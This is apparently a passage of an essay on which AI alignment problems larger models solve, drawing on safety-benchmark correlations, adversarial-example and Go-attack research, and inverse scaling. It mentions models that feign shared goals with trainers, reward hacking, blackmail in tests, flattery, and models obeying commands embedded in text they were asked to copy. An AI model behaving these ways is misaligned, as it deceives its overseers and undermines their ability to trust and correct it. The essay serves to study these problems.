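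How much easier this makes alignment depends on what developers can do with it. One commenter pointed out that a program could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment. Others replied that a stranger would lack context and be too slow, whereas a language model can follow a plan as it develops. They also suggested making AI systems reason in words that people can read, which later helped researchers catch misaligned models.

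### A rule about scores

One possible explanation for all this is that scale removes a problem when solving it lowers the model's training loss (roughly, its error in predicting text) or raises its reward, but not when the model can get the same score without solving it.

Working out what a pronoun refers to helps a model predict the rest of a story, and knowing what people value helps it predict what they will write. Training corrects a false belief about chemistry because the belief leads to wrong answers. A bad goal may not lead to wrong answers because, as Hubinger warned, a model can pretend to share its trainers' aims. Trainers can punish bad conduct as firmly as mistakes in chemistry, but only while they can recognise it.

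The main results from Ren and colleagues allow a rough test of the rule. Ren and colleagues ranked 26 chat models by overall ability and by their scores on safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Safety test | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical in everyday situations | 82% |
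| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving the kind of replies people prefer | 79% |
| Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −28% to −43% |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −46% to −53% |
| Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |

For comparison, scores on two American college-entrance math tests correlate at about 82%. The title of Ren and colleagues' paper refers to the danger that a company could train a bigger model, score higher on a test like the top three, and advertise the gain as safety progress. They found that around half of the safety tests they examined largely measured general ability.

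The top of the table fits the rule, because moral knowledge is a kind of knowledge. Flattery fits too, if the people who rate a model's answers prefer to be told they are right. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was almost as negative (−66%) for models that had never been trained on ratings. Perhaps more capable models are better at noticing what a user believes, and models learn to flatter from people, who often write what their readers want to hear.

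The models behind these figures date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers trained them differently, so some of the correlations may reflect company policy more than scale. Ren and colleagues warn that plausible verbal arguments were a poor guide to which tests would track ability. The rule above is an argument of that kind, and fitting it to known results is easier than using it to predict new ones.

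### Guessing and cheating

Ren and colleagues used a test of social bias that has two versions. In one, the text contains enough information to answer the question, and more capable models did better, with a correlation of 77%. In the other, the text doesn't contain enough information and the right response is to say so. More capable models did somewhat worse on that version (−37%).

OpenAI researchers offered an explanation in 2025 for why models invent answers, and it would apply here as well. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a chance p of guessing correctly then earns p points on average by guessing, so guessing never costs it anything. If a wrong answer instead lost k points, guessing would earn

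p − k(1 − p)

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Larger models know more, so they need to guess on fewer questions, but they don't automatically get better at judging how likely they are to be right. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 20% between chat models' accuracy and how well their confidence matched it. The match was also worse in chat models than in models trained only to predict text. Developers may therefore reduce invented answers more by changing how they score answers than by training a larger model.

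Reward hacking is the clearest example of the rule. Scale has not removed it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and a more capable model can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. But a problem that remains at scale isn't necessarily hard to fix. Anthropic almost eliminated blackmail in its tests, partly by changing what earned a high score.

### Nine thousand papers

Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a model fail. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini showed alignment researchers a picture of a cat that a network had recognised with 88% confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, the network classified the picture as guacamole with 99% confidence.

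Carlini said researchers had written over nine thousand papers on this problem in ten years and made very limited progress. The best defences seemed to be improving steadily around 2020 but hardly improved over the next four years. This is discouraging because image defences are unusually easy to check. Carlini could tell within about two days whether one worked. For language models, nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer, so Carlini expected researchers to publish defences without anyone knowing whether they worked. Text might be easier to defend than images because it has fewer possible inputs, but the defences would still be harder to evaluate.

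Later results mostly support this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences for language models against attackers who adapted to each one, and concluded that several offered "no meaningful security". *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that those attackers got past twelve defences. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) finds that defences have improved substantially against known attacks but become much less reliable once the attacker adapts.

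Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept in *Position* that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved. They also mention a more hopeful reading, that progress looks slow because researchers have moved from simplified puzzles to real security problems. But those puzzles, including the one about altered images, are still largely unsolved.

The rule accounts for this fairly well. Deliberately altered inputs are so rare in ordinary training data that a model loses almost nothing by failing on them. Ren and colleagues found that networks' performance on naturally confusing, unaltered photographs had a 98% correlation with their general accuracy. For altered images the correlation was −42%, though they measured this only among networks trained to resist such attacks.

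### Go programs that lose to weak players

Such weaknesses appear even in Go, where they should be easy to remove. The best programs play far better than people, an opponent has only a limited number of legal moves, and it is always clear who won. Yet researchers trained an opponent with an odd strategy that beat a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. Amateurs can easily learn to counter the strategy.

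KataGo learns mainly by playing against itself, so it had probably won its training games without ever needing to handle such positions. The rule would then predict that the weakness should disappear once training included them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this and two other defences:

1. KataGo's developer had added examples of the strategy to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won up to 92% of games.
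2. Tseng and colleagues put a program through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker then won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defender.
3. They built a program on a different type of neural network. Scientific American reports that an attacker won 78% of games against it.

Letting the programs search longer before each move helped, but didn't remove the weakness. The newest version tested, from May 2024, lost 56% of games even when it searched very deeply. The attackers are not good players. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that his team had beaten them fairly easily.

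The rule doesn't easily explain these results. Once the odd positions were in the training games, a program that handled them properly would have earned more reward, but the programs seem to have learned only the particular versions they had seen. The rule may still hold if memorising those versions was another way to get the score. But it would then be much less useful, because developers can't tell beforehand whether a model will find such a substitute.

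### Trends that reversed

Some abilities get worse as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest, with cash prizes, to find examples. The contest received 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes, all of the lowest grade because no entry met the standard for a higher one. People found the winning tasks easy, agreeing with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

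| Task | Right answer | Common mistake of larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a sentence that contains a spelling error | Keep the error | Correct it |
| Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | Heavy | Fonder |
| Give the first digit of π after redefining π as 462 | 4 | 3 |
| Say whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon | Pigeon | Dog |

Training a model to predict text encourages most of these mistakes. Suppose a saying appears 10,000 times in the training data, ten of them with a changed ending. A model that always predicts the usual ending is right 99.9% of the time. Learning to recognize the exceptions would lower its loss only slightly further, so a model may need to be much larger to learn them.

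Several of the trends reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tried the 11 tasks on a model trained with about five times as much computing power as any in the contest. Performance still got worse with size on four tasks, but on six it fell and then rose again, and on one it improved throughout. Showing the model one solved example stopped the steady decline on those four. Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier one that looks similar, such as completing the familiar saying. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the easy one, and large ones learn to ignore it.

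The larger model still did no better than the smallest one on many of the tasks. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on a logic puzzle that most other large models had failed, but it did worse than every GPT-3 model at changing the endings of famous sayings.

One task required models to copy or capitalise a sentence without obeying any command it contained. With scale, models improved as they learned to copy, then got worse as they became better at following instructions and began to obey the command. The ability to understand instructions, which Barnett found reassuring, made them easier to hijack.

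Newer research has found similar effects. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), larger models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of questions, depending on the test. So scale still helps on most questions. But alignment researchers can often experiment only on small models, and their results may be wrong about even the direction of a trend.

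### What scale could do for alignment

If the rule is roughly right, larger models will keep getting better at understanding requests, predicting what people would object to, and doing the parts of alignment research that have a clear test. It now seems unlikely that a superintelligence would destroy the world because it misunderstood a request. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave problems like this to scale and work on the ones that will remain.

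The problems that did not go away with scale include admitting ignorance when a guess would score better, resisting deliberate attacks, and behaving well when nobody can check. Making sure an AI has good aims, and doesn't just act as though it does, is another, and scale could make it harder.

Barnett's argument suggests that if a model can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, developers can use its judgments as the reward on some problems that people have no time to check, so that behaving well raises the score there too. But the judge would also be a neural network, and training would search for whatever it scores highly. That search could find the judge's mistakes much as the weak Go players found KataGo's. Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require them to solve adversarial examples first, and a plan that relies on an AI judge may not meet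 that condition.
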